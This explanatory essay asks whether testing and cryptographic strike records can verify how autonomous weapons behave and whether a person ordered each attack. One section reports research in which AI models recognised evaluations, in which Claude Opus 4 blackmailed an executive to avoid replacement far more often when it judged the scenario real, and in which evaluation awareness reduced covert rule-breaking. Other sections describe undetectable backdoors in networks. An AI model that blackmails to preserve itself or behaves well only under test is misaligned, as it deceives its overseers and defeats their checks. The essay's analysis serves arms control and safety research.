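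## Can testing show how an autonomous weapon will behave in combat?

Nobody can tell from a neural network's weights what it will treat as a target, so armies have to find out by running it. They set out trucks, tanks, buses and human dummies on a range, fly the munition over them and record what it attacks. More trials help an honest owner a good deal in predicting whether the weapon will do the same in a war. They may not help a foreign inspector at all, because the owner may have made the weapon behave well only while she watches.

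### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a searching munition attacks the wrong thing in a fraction p of its engagements, and nobody knows p. If the trials are independent and their conditions match those of the war, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. After n clean trials, the owner can reject, with 95 percent confidence, every value of p that would have made such a run less than 5 percent likely. The largest value left is:

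p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is roughly the natural logarithm of 20. After 100 trials without an error, the owner can claim only that the munition errs in fewer than about 3 attacks in 100.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Wrong attacks at that rate if 50,000 drones attack once each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 50 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 5 |

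Good weapons will often fail such a test. A munition that errs once in 2,000 attacks has half the error rate in the middle row, yet it has only a 22 percent chance of completing 2,995 trials without an error. A tester who allows one error needs about 4,740 trials to support the same claim.

If each live trial destroyed a munition worth $50,000, the trials in the middle row would cost about $150 million and those in the bottom row about $1.5 billion. Owners can save money by using dummy warheads, breaking off just before impact, or testing in simulation, where a million runs cost little. But a million simulated runs without a failure only show that the failure rate is low inside the simulator. Testers still need real flights to show that the simulated trucks, weather and jamming resemble real ones closely enough.

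### Why combat breaks the assumptions

The formula treats each trial as a random draw from the conditions of the war. Engineers use the term distribution shift when a system meets conditions that differ from those of its training and testing. Suppose that 30 of 3,000 error-free trials took place in snow. The upper bound for snow alone is then 9.5 percent. An army using this munition in a winter campaign could not rule out errors in nearly one attack in ten, even though its test report would correctly give an overall bound of 1 in 1,000. The trials set no bound for untested conditions, such as smoke from a burning refinery.

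The trials may also not be independent. If a team makes 30 flights a day past the same vehicles in the same light, all 30 may succeed or fail for the same reason. In the worst case, 3,000 flights over 100 days amount to only 100 independent trials, which raises the bound to about 3 percent. In war, this dependence makes failures cluster. Unlike pilots, who make different mistakes, ten thousand drones with the same network may all make the same mistake on the same day.

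An enemy will look for the mistakes an autonomous weapon makes. Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes how engineers on a DARPA project spent six days training a robot's software to detect people as a squad of US Marines walked around in front of it. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach the robot undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed up as a fir tree. The software detected none of the eight. An average failure rate is a poor guide to how a system will perform against opponents like these, because they choose the conditions in which it does worst and keep using them for as long as they work.

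Weapons also interact with other machines. In March 2003, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the Kuwaiti border, killing both crew members. The British inquiry found that the Patriot's software had classified the jet as an anti-radar missile because of its flight path, and that the equipment meant to identify the jet as friendly had probably failed. In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted that coalition aircraft had made about 41,000 flights in 30 days, with some 60 Patriot units deployed. Those units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare failure was likely to occur. Testers can run several of their own systems together on a range, but they can't include the enemy's systems.

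Finally, the 2,995 clean trials describe only the software version that the testers flew. If engineers retrain the network a month later to cope with new camouflage, it may get better at that but make more mistakes with buses. They can look for new errors by running the revised network on recordings from earlier flights, which is inexpensive and catches many of them. But the recordings include only what the camera recorded on the path the old version flew, and the new version might fly a different one.

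Trials are much better at finding common faults than at ruling out rare ones. A munition that mistakes a bus for a troop carrier one time in fifty has a 98 percent chance of making that mistake at least once in 200 passes over buses. An honest owner who tests widely can remove many such faults before anyone gets hurt, but she cannot get a reliable failure rate from the test range for a war against an opponent who adapts.

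### What mathematical proof can add

Engineers can avoid the limits of sampling with formal verification, in which a program proves that a network's output has some property for every input in a defined set. This has worked best where the inputs are a few numbers with a clear meaning. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz and colleagues proved properties of networks built for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each network had 300 artificial neurons, or small computing units, and took five inputs, including the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both. One property concerned the network's score for the advice "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft was far away and much slower. Katz and colleagues also proved that such problems are NP-complete, so the time known methods need can grow extremely fast as networks get larger.

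For image recognition, researchers usually prove a more modest property called local robustness. Take one photograph x and a small number ε:

for every image x′ in which no pixel differs from x by more than ε, the network gives x′ the same label as x

The tools have improved a lot. In 2025 the networks in VNN-COMP, an annual competition for these tools, ranged from the 300-neuron collision-avoidance networks to VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, though the changes permitted to VGG-16's pictures were tiny. Size is therefore no longer an absolute barrier, but the guarantees remain narrow. *CTBench* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) compared methods of training networks to be easier to verify. The test used a standard set of photographs only 32 pixels wide. With the best methods, the network's answer could be proved both correct and stable for a little under two-thirds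 of the pictures when each colour value could change by up to 2 steps out of 255, and for a little over a third when it could change by up to 8. Turning a truck by ten degrees or throwing a net over it changes the pixels by far more than 8 steps.

An image often does not show a person's legal status, so larger proofs would not establish that a network attacks only combatants, even if someone could define in pixels what a person looks like. A man lying beside a rifle may be a sniper taking aim or a wounded soldier, whom the law protects. If both look the same in the image, any network that gives one answer per image must be wrong about one of them. A human pilot who sees only the video has the same difficulty, but he can wait, look from another angle or ask someone on the ground.

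A network can also behave differently on a drone than it did in the tool that verified it, because processors vary in how they round numbers and add them up. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) showed that a dishonest designer could exploit this by building a network that responds to the order and precision of the arithmetic, so that the deployed version does not behave as proved. Every verification tool tested in the study was vulnerable. An honest owner needs to worry only about accidental differences, which are probably small, but an inspector would need a proof that covers the actual processor.

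Proof is more useful for limits on area and duration, because these can be defined exactly. For example, engineers could prove that a munition's guidance software ends the attack if the munition is outside a box on the map or has flown for 20 minutes. The proof would assume that the munition's position data is correct, so false satellite-navigation signals could still lead it out of the box.

### What lawyers can conclude from the tests

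A state uses test results in its legal review of a new weapon. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to determine whether using the weapon would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". The duty begins when a state studies or develops a weapon and also covers weapons bought abroad. Boulanin (2015), in *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy*, written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, divides the review into three steps. Reviewers first ask whether a treaty or custom already bans or restricts the weapon. If no specific rule applies, they apply general ones, such as the bans on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. If no rule applies at all, they consider the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience.

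The state that wants the weapon conducts the review. Article 36 does not prescribe a procedure, and no international body oversees the result. Boulanin noted that the vast majority of states had no review procedure in 2015, although the law requires one. Practitioners recommend bringing in military, medical and technical experts as well as lawyers. The United States is not a party to the Protocol but conducts legal reviews under its own policy.

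When the reviewers assess a rifle, they can assume that the soldier holding it will distinguish civilians from fighters. A munition that searches for targets makes part of that distinction in software, so the reviewers depend on trials to predict how well the software will do so. Boulanin expected such reviews to need complex and expensive tests of performance and of the risk of losing control, which gives states a reason to share methods and costs.

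A legal review normally covers a weapon's expected use, not every possible misuse. If a munition has proved reliable only against warships, lawyers might approve it for use on the open sea and write that condition into its operating procedures. This is a sensible way to handle distribution shift, as long as commanders still respect the condition when fighting moves to a harbour full of civilian ferries. States generally accept that a modification needs a new review if it may affect a weapon's capability or effect. A new target type would clearly qualify, but it is less clear whether weekly retraining to improve recognition in fog would. Lawyers could hardly keep up if every retraining needed a review.

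### The American rules

The United States publishes its internal rules for testing and approving autonomous weapons in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive requires realistic trials against "adaptive adversaries" and analysis of unexpected behaviour. A weapon must complete an engagement within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask the operator.

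Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development. They are the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A weapon needs a second approval before it enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering. At this stage, the officials check that the tests covered realistic conditions and possible enemy action, that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves, and that the legal review is complete.

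The directive sets no maximum failure rate. It refers to "sufficient confidence" and defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while meeting the mission's objectives. A reader therefore cannot tell whether an approved weapon completed 300 trials without a failure or 30,000.

It is more specific about updates. After the first operational tests, engineers must check that each software change has left critical safety features intact, and must identify any new operating states, meaning conditions that the system can be in. The Pentagon's director of operational testing can order further trials of those states or of the whole weapon. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets or environment that goes beyond the original approval requires a new senior review. If engineers retrain a weapon every week, how often it needs a new review would depend largely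 on which changes officials consider substantial.

The testing rules apply even to weapons that need no senior review. These include supervised systems that defend bases, crewed vehicles or deployed drones by targeting objects rather than people, and weapons the military intends to use only semi-autonomously, against targets an operator has selected. In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but the waiver as written does not cover the testing rules. Congress has since legislated on these waivers in the defence act for fiscal 2026. The legislation database AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* lists the section under the heading "Notification of waivers".

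The word "intends" matters because, as Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* observes, some weapons that can already operate fully autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. Its example is the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. The drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack. The chair of the GGE settled on the opposite approach, in which only capability counts. Under the American approach, a weapon's autonomous mode might get little testing because nobody plans to use it. Commanders need approval to switch to such a mode, but if they obtained a waiver during a war, they might be relying on behaviour that nobody had tried on a range.

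The 2023 version was still the latest when the Congressional Research Service (2026) described it in March. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. Any update may change the details given above. The memorandum also ordered standard methods of testing AI for national security within 120 days. It calls for both rigorous testing and removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and these aims may conflict when a clean record takes thousands of flights. In a letter to the Pentagon in June, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyse the risks, and asked in particular how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons from killing American troops.

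The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill, finished on 10 June 2026, would write the existing review into law, set criteria for testing and create a repository of failures and near misses. The repository would be valuable because it would gather evidence from actual use, which trials cannot supply. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the bill would have the office of operational testing confirm that weapons work in realistic conditions, while the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds.

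Other governments learn little from this process about any particular weapon. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had been or would be reviewed. In June 2026, DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still described the department as largely unforthcoming. An ally may trust the process, but a rival has only the published rules and the American government's word that it follows them.

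### Why a test cannot rule out a hidden mode

An inspector invited to the owner's range might pick 20 homing drones at random, fly each one 150 times without ordering an attack, and see none of them fire. If the owner is honest, those 3,000 flights are good evidence that the drones wait for orders. But a dishonest owner could program the drones to attack without an order only after a certain date, inside the enemy's territory, or after receiving a secret code by radio. The formula would then not apply, because it assumes that test flights resemble war flights in every way that affects the outcome.

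The inspector cannot find such a code by trial and error. A code of 64 binary digits has about 18 billion billion possible values, and trying them all at a million a second would take more than 580,000 years. Goldwasser and colleagues proved a stronger result in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). Under standard assumptions in cryptography, a dishonest trainer can alter a network so that someone with a secret key can change its answer to almost any input, while nobody without the key can feasibly find, by testing, even one input on which the altered network and the original differ.

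Volkswagen deceived American regulators with a much cruder trick. The regulators measured exhaust from new cars in a laboratory, with the wheels turning on rollers. From the 2009 model year, the company sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected the official test from signals such as steering wheel position, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. The software let the emission controls work fully during the test but turned them down on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

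In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published measurements made with portable equipment while driving on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times. The International Council on Clean Transportation had commissioned the work expecting American diesels to be clean. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year and admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold approval for its next models.

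Unlike an arms inspector, the car regulators could buy a car from a dealer, drive it wherever they liked and stop the model's sale. In peacetime, an inspector cannot test a foreign army's drone on the battlefield. At most, she could imitate a war on the range by jamming the drone's radio link, feeding it false coordinates and setting its clock forward. These tests would have defeated a trick like Volkswagen's and would probably catch a careless cheat, but they would not expose a mode that waits for a secret code. Mittelsteadt assumes that a state with enough will and resources could deceive inspectors, but he thinks that uncertainty about discovery can still discourage some cheating.

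A test can prove a violation much more easily than compliance. If a drone attacks a truck without an order in one flight, the inspector knows that it can attack autonomously, whatever happened in the other 2,999 flights. The owner might call the attack a malfunction, but would then have to explain why a weapon that supposedly needs a person's order could fire without one.

### AI models that recognise a test

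Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to detect emissions tests, but general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, can behave differently in tests without anyone having planned it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them to identify which came from tests. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the one from a test as more likely to be a test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the human comparison group.

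Recognizing that they are being tested changes how AI models behave in at least some situations. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues put models in charge of a fictional company's email and gave them a chance to blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 percent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in under 7 percent of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. That comparison alone does not show that recognizing the test caused the difference. Schoen and colleagues provided stronger evidence of causation in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They altered the models' written reasoning and found that awareness of being evaluated made covert rule-breaking less frequent, while unawareness made it more frequent.

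These findings do not carry over to the small networks on most drones. A network that marks vehicles in a video frame has no text about tests in its training data and does not reason about its situation. It may perform worse in combat than on the test range because combat conditions differ from those it was trained on (distribution shift). It would contain a hidden trigger only if a person had put one there.

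The findings matter more for the software that directs the drones. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that a program that chooses targets and assigns drones to them should itself count as an autonomous weapon. If an army used a general-purpose model for that work, the model might follow the rules of engagement more strictly in an exercise than in a battle. The army's test results could then be misleading even if nobody had falsified them. The experiments involved office tasks and invented companies, so they do not show how large the effect would be in targeting software.

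Testers could make an exercise harder for the model to recognise by feeding it recordings of real operations. The recordings would supply genuine radio traffic and sensor errors, but would not change in response to the model's choices. If the model sent a drone somewhere that no drone had gone in the original operation, the testers would have to invent what the drone found there.

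## Can records prove that a person ordered each attack?

An inspector cannot rule out a hidden autonomous mode by reading a drone's code or by flying it, so Gubrud and Altmann proposed in 2013 to check attacks afterward. For each attack, the drone's owner would have to show that a person had selected the target and given the order. Diplomats in Geneva soon began to say that nobody could verify a ban on autonomous weapons. Gubrud replied in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* (2014) that this might be true of a ban on the weapons themselves, but that an outside body could well verify a requirement that a person control each use of force. Altmann restated the scheme in 2024 with several additions.

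### One strike, step by step

Suppose an armed drone that fires missiles and then returns to base is watching a road on 14 March. The scheme needs two recorders at the control station and two on the drone. The "black boxes" store the full record of each attack, and the owner keeps that record. The "glass boxes" store only short codes and times, and anyone may study how they work.

| Time | Event | What the recorders keep |
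|---|---|---|
| 14:02:00 | The operator and the commander insert physical keys, without which the weapon will not work | Codes identifying both people |
| 14:06:20 | The operator marks a truck on the screen | Video and data on the screen, a second video of the operator's hands and console, and all commands |
| 14:06:40.2 | The operator presses the fire button | The time of the order, in the console's glass box |
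| 14:06:41.0 | The missile leaves the drone | The time of firing, in the drone's glass box, and a hash of the drone's own data |
| 14:06:45 | The console closes its record and computes the hash | The hash, next to the time of the order |
| 14:06:46 | The console sends the hash and time to the drone | A copy in the drone's glass box |

The hash is the same kind of short code that an inspector might use to check software, but here it is computed from the record of the attack. Gubrud and Altmann call the hash and the time of the order, taken together, a use-of-force identifier:

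identifier = (hash of the console's record, time of the order)

The order must come before the firing, because an order given at 14:06:58 cannot have caused a launch at 14:06:41. The copy of the identifier on the drone shows that this drone was in contact with this console at about the time of the attack.

Inspectors from the treaty organisation visit from time to time to download the contents of the glass boxes and check that the boxes work and are properly installed. Altmann adds a quicker route, in which control stations send their hash codes to a national server and the organisation downloads them over a secure channel. Speed matters because a hash commits the owner to a record only once the hash is out of the owner's reach. Until then, only the seals on the box protect the record from tampering, and the box sits in the owner's control station.

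In December, the organisation asks for the record of the attack on the truck. Altmann expects a delay of months, though probably not much more than a year, so that the record no longer helps the enemy. The owner hands over the record, and the organisation computes its hash and compares it with the code it has held since spring. The table shows what the organisation would find if the owner had followed the rules, and in three cases where it had broken them. The codes are invented and shortened.

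| | Proper strike | Record edited in June | No order | Order added afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time of order | 14:06:40.2 | 14:06:40.2 | None | 14:06:58.0 |
| Time of firing | 14:06:41.0 | 14:06:41.0 | 14:06:41.0 | 14:06:41.0 |
| Hash held since spring | 7c1e…90b4 | 7c1e…90b4 | None | 4d88…a3e1 |
| Hash of the record handed over | 7c1e…90b4 | e25a…1f07 | No record | 4d88…a3e1 |

The edited record fails the hash check even if the owner changed only one frame of video. The mismatch does not show what the owner changed or why, and a damaged disk would also cause one. In the last case the hashes match because nobody has altered the record, and only the times reveal the violation.

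### What the organisation learns

A thief who stole the organisation's database could read the times stored with the hashes, which would show an enemy how many attacks each control station ordered and at what hours it was busiest. Gubrud and Altmann write that the thief would get only "strings of gibberish", but that is true only of the hashes. The owner could avoid this problem by hashing the times as well and revealing them later, although the organisation could then not compare the times of order and firing until it asked for them.

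The full record is more sensitive, since the drone's video shows how good its camera is. Gubrud and Altmann want the owner to be able to reveal only selected details, but a single hash covers the whole record, so the organisation would need all of it to check the hash. Cryptographers have had a solution since the late 1970s. The console hashes each part of the record separately, then hashes the list of results. The owner can hand over the film of the operator's hands and the log of commands, and only the hashes of the other parts. The organisation can confirm that the parts it received came from the original record without seeing the drone's video.

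Arms controllers are considering similar methods for nuclear weapons. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes a "Warhead Passport" that would let states track individual warheads without revealing secrets. Inspections under earlier treaties were often too blunt or too intrusive to do this.

### How many records to check

The organisation could ask for a record because an attack looked suspicious, for instance because it happened too fast for a person to have ordered it. It could also choose records at random. Suppose that 20 of an army's 1,000 attacks were autonomous and the organisation checks 100. The chance that its sample includes at least one of the 20 is:

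1 − (980/1000) × (979/999) × … × (881/901) ≈ 0.88

About 140 checks would raise the chance of finding at least one autonomous attack to 95 percent. The number of checks needed hardly grows with the size of the war. If 2 percent of 100,000 attacks were autonomous, about 150 checks would be enough. Rarer violations would take many more checks to find.

| Autonomous attacks among 1,000 | Chance that 100 checks include one | Checks needed for 95 percent |
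|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88 percent | About 140 |
| 2 | 19 percent | 777 |
| 1 | 10 percent | 950 |

The sample would therefore probably include an autonomous attack if an army carries them out regularly, but probably not if it has done so only once.

The calculation assumes that the organisation's reviewers would recognise any record of a violation they checked. If they recognised only half of such records, the chance of finding a violation in 100 checks would fall from 88 percent to about 64 percent. If they recognised one in ten, it would be about 18 percent.

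Random checks are not needed to find the crudest violations, because a computer can compare all 1,000 firing times with all the identifiers and list every launch that has no earlier order. In the remaining violations, the owner has carefully produced an identifier with a plausible time and a record that looks normal. Recognizing these violations is the weak point, because if the owner has done this well, even checking every record might not reveal them.

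The organisation must also decide how to treat lost records. Control stations burn down and disks fail, so some honest owners will be unable to produce a record. But if the treaty excused the loss of 2 percent of records, a dishonest owner with 1,000 records could use that allowance to hide 20 violations.

### Attacks that leave no record

The scheme covers only weapons that their owners have declared. Gubrud and Altmann would require states to register every remotely operated weapon with the organisation, but a state could keep 500 drones off the register, and no glass box would record what they did. Registration still helps, because using an attack drone without a registered glass box is a violation in itself. An investigator would have to find the drone's wreck and show whose it was, but she would not have to prove that the drone chose its own target.

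Registration is expensive relative to the price of a small drone. Ukraine and Russia now build attack drones by the million, many for a few hundred dollars each, and a sealed recorder with its own clock and launch sensor could cost as much as the drone. Altmann considers the added cost negligible compared with that of developing and maintaining the weapons, which is reasonable for an aircraft worth millions.

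An owner could also register a drone and then stop its glass box from recording an attack. Gubrud and Altmann suggest that the box could detect a launch with its own sensor, through a signal from the weapon, or both. A dishonest owner can suppress the signal, so the box needs its own sensor, such as one that responds to the jolt when a missile leaves the rail. Inspectors could also count missiles. If a base received 40 and has 10 left, its glass boxes should have recorded 30 launches. Inspectors would need access to ammunition stores, which the 2013 paper does not discuss.

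Deleting an entry after the event is easier to prevent. Each new code can include the one before it:

new code = hash(new record, previous code)

When each entry's code depends on the code before it, removing one attack from the middle of the list invalidates every later code. Commercial time-stamping services have used such chains successfully since the 1990s. However, a chain can't reveal an attack that was never recorded.

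### Staged operators and false clocks

A more ambitious way to cheat would be to let the drone attack by itself and have someone at the console press the button whenever a light came on. The keys would be genuine, the times would be in the right order and the hash would match. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command. They aim to make the evidence hard to forge, and the hash helps because the owner must have the false record ready within seconds of the attack.

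That safeguard was stronger in 2013 than it is now. A convincing film of an operator's hands would have required an operator then, but software can now generate the film, which hardly depends on what the target looks like. Some commercial cameras sign each picture with a secret key to show that it came from the camera, and a glass box could use such a camera. But the owner could try to extract the key, as with the chips used for attestation, or point the camera at a screen showing a fake film. Inspectors could also interview the operators named in the records, but there is not yet a good defence against staging.

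False clocks are easier to deal with. Suppose the drone fires on its own at 14:06:41 and an operator presses the button at 14:06:55. If the owner has set the console's clock 20 seconds slow, the order will be stamped 14:06:35 and appear to come first. The drone's glass box could expose this by recording when the identifier arrived. In the proper strike it arrived five seconds after the launch, but here it would arrive about 20 seconds after. The launch and arrival times both come from the drone's clock, so changing the console's clock would not hide the delay.

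The owner could still say that jamming had delayed the message. It would be better if the console sent a short code with the order to fire, and the drone's glass box logged the code's arrival before the launch. One clock would then record both the arrival and the launch. The console would send a second code later for the complete record. Gubrud and Altmann do not describe this step, but it needs no new technology.

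### Jamming, and weapons that destroy themselves

Jamming can also make an honest owner look guilty. If the link fails just after the operator presses the button, the identifying code never reaches the drone, and the organisation finds a launch without a matching copy. Calling this a violation would be unfair, but a treaty that accepted jamming as an excuse would excuse a great many attacks, since both sides in Ukraine jam each other constantly. Sending the code with the order would solve most of the problem, because any drone that received the order would also have the code. A modern hash takes up only 32 bytes, so it would add little to the message. Some drones now trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming does not affect, so the original scheme would work for them unchanged.

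A more serious difficulty is that many attack drones destroy their recorders when they explode on the target. Altmann proposes that such a weapon send its data to the control station before the attack, and that the station compute and store both hashes. This would preserve a record, but both hashes would then come from equipment the owner controls, with no separate recorder on the weapon to check them against. A homing drone that lost its link in the last seconds could not send data from those seconds. Altmann says that the rules for self-destroying weapons still have to be worked out.

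The scheme therefore works best for large drones that return to base. It works least well for homing drones and searching munitions, which are cheaper, more numerous, and among the weapons most likely to attack on their own.

### Codes that grow old

Hash functions do not stay secure forever. In 2017, researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced two different files with the same code under SHA-1, which had been a standard for two decades. If an owner could prepare a true attack record and a harmless one with the same code in advance, it could later hand over whichever it preferred. Finding a new file to match an existing code is much harder, so old records would not immediately become worthless.

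Engineers know how to manage this. The console can compute codes with two unrelated hash functions, so that a cheat would have to defeat both. The organisation can also have owners rehash their stored records with a newer function, as long as they do it before the old one fails. Altmann's limit of about a year helps, since few records would have to stay secure for long. The owner and the organisation would still need to replace the software in thousands of sealed boxes occasionally, and each replacement would be an opportunity to tamper with the boxes.

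### Has anyone built it?

In 2013 Gubrud and Altmann called their proposal a "conceptual sketch". Eleven years later, Altmann wrote that it still needed research, development and testing, and a systematic study of how states might cheat. No public account of a complete prototype seems to have appeared since. Several parts already exist. Armed forces routinely record their remote-controlled attacks, and the hashing software is in everyday use. But the parts that would have to resist a hostile owner, such as the sealed clock, the launch sensor and the camera, have not been publicly tested in this role.

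Altmann suggests starting with simulations, which computer scientists could run without any government's help, although tests on real hardware would need it. He points to the United Kingdom–Norway Initiative, in which experts from the two countries rehearsed how inspectors might confirm the dismantling of a nuclear warhead without learning its design. He also suggests that states could use the records before any treaty exists. A trusted intermediary would hold the hashes and confirm on request that a recording is authentic.

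Gubrud was more confident in 2014. He expected the scheme to support "rigorous verification" when someone suspected an autonomous attack, and thought this should be enough to deter such attacks. His conclusion is hard to accept because nobody has tried to defeat the system. The scheme would probably deter an army from openly letting its larger drones fire without orders, because those launches would lack identifiers and covering them up would take many people.

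### What a valid record proves

A valid record from an honest owner shows that a person gave an order before the weapon fired, but not whether the person studied the target for ten minutes or pressed the button because the software had drawn a red box around it.

Gubrud and Altmann asked whether an operator must move a cursor over the target, or whether saying "Go" would be enough when the machine offered only one target. They proposed requiring an unmistakable action to select the target whenever there is any ambiguity, and another to start the attack. Requiring two actions makes an accidental attack less likely, but a bored or hurried operator can perform both without thinking.

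The record would contain some clues, such as how long the target was on the screen, whether the operator zoomed in, and whether civilians were visible. But the recording begins just before the operator selects the target. In many air campaigns, analysts choose the targets hours or days earlier in another building, and the record would not include their work. To cover that work, the owner would have to keep and hash the file on each target from the moment somebody first proposed it, including the name of each person who approved it and how long each of them took.

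### Lavender

The best-known allegations of approval without scrutiny concern the Israeli military in Gaza. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call, reported that the military had used an AI system of that name to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects for assassination. According to the passage that Longreads (2024) reprinted, officers had sweeping approval to adopt the system's lists early in the war and did not have to check thoroughly why it had chosen someone. One source said that people often served as a "rubber stamp" and that he would spend about 20 seconds on a target, just to make sure it was a man.

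Fortune (2024) relayed figures of up to 37,000 people listed and 90 percent accuracy, but cautioned that the sources were unnamed and that it could not verify their accounts. If the figures are right, one analyst spending 20 seconds on each name could review the whole list in about 206 hours, and about 3,700 names would be wrong.

The Israeli military denied most of this in a reply that the AI Incident Database reproduces in *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). The military said that it did not use AI to identify militants or predict who was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

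A later *Washington Post* investigation, which the NZ Herald republished, drew on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people, and it supports parts of both accounts. An intelligence official said that an officer must sign off on every recommendation, and vetting could take from three minutes to five hours, much longer than 20 seconds. But three people said that Lavender gave each person a score for the likelihood of being a militant, which contradicts the denial. According to two people, the military had required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a prediction, but cut this to one at the start of the war. One soldier said that poorly trained troops sometimes attacked without any confirmation, and another person said that at certain times the only check was that the target was male.

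*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the *Post* in saying that the early reports of approval within seconds were probably incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. But the *Post* also describes checks that went no further than the target's sex, so "incorrect" is too strong, at least for some units at some times. The point about commanders is persuasive, because if they decide that a high score is enough, an analyst who approves a name in 20 seconds is following orders and has not been misled by the machine. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the military's systems.

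+972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* stresses that Israel was not relying on fully autonomous weapons. People approved the targets and other people dropped the bombs. If the glass-box scheme had covered these strikes, each might have produced a valid record. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that AI gave mass bombardment the appearance of thousands of legally defensible decisions. Authentic orders could strengthen that appearance if the public took each one as proof that someone had exercised judgement.

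The American campaign against Iran in 2026 shows how hard it is to determine where judgement failed. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that a strike on the first day destroyed a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, mostly students. American policy required people to select all targets, but Defense One (2026) interpreted the strike as a sign that Maven, the military's AI-assisted targeting software, let planners move faster than people could check. The Decoder, citing a *Los Angeles Times* report on the investigation, describes a more ordinary failure, in which staff missed an analyst's note about changes at the site and computer systems did not share data. A recording of the final order would not have shown which explanation was right.

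### Experiments on trust in machine advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. The opposite error, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine, is called algorithm aversion. Researchers can measure both in experiments because they know the right answer, but investigators of real strikes often don't.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants saw pictures of aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each belonged to their own military or the enemy's. In most rounds they then received advice, which could be wrong, from what they were told was an AI or a human analyst, and they changed their answer in 23 percent of these rounds. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20 percent for people with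 the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those in the middle and 16 percent for those with the most. Trust in AI advice seems to rise with a little knowledge of AI and then fall with more.

However, changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake. In the practice rounds, participants correctly identified an average of only 2.65 of 5 aircraft, hardly better than tossing a coin, and someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to advice.

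Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. For this comparison they used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent of all trials, including those in which the advice was right, and civilians did so in 9.0 percent. For trials with wrong advice only, and after adjusting for differences such as skill at the task, the estimates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 44 to 45 percent of trials.

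The cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser had been through extensive testing (8.5 percent of cases) than when it was still in testing (4.6 percent), while the civilians made almost no distinction. Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the results but say they cannot prove it. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, the civilians had answered three years earlier, and misidentifying a picture in the experiment could not kill anyone.

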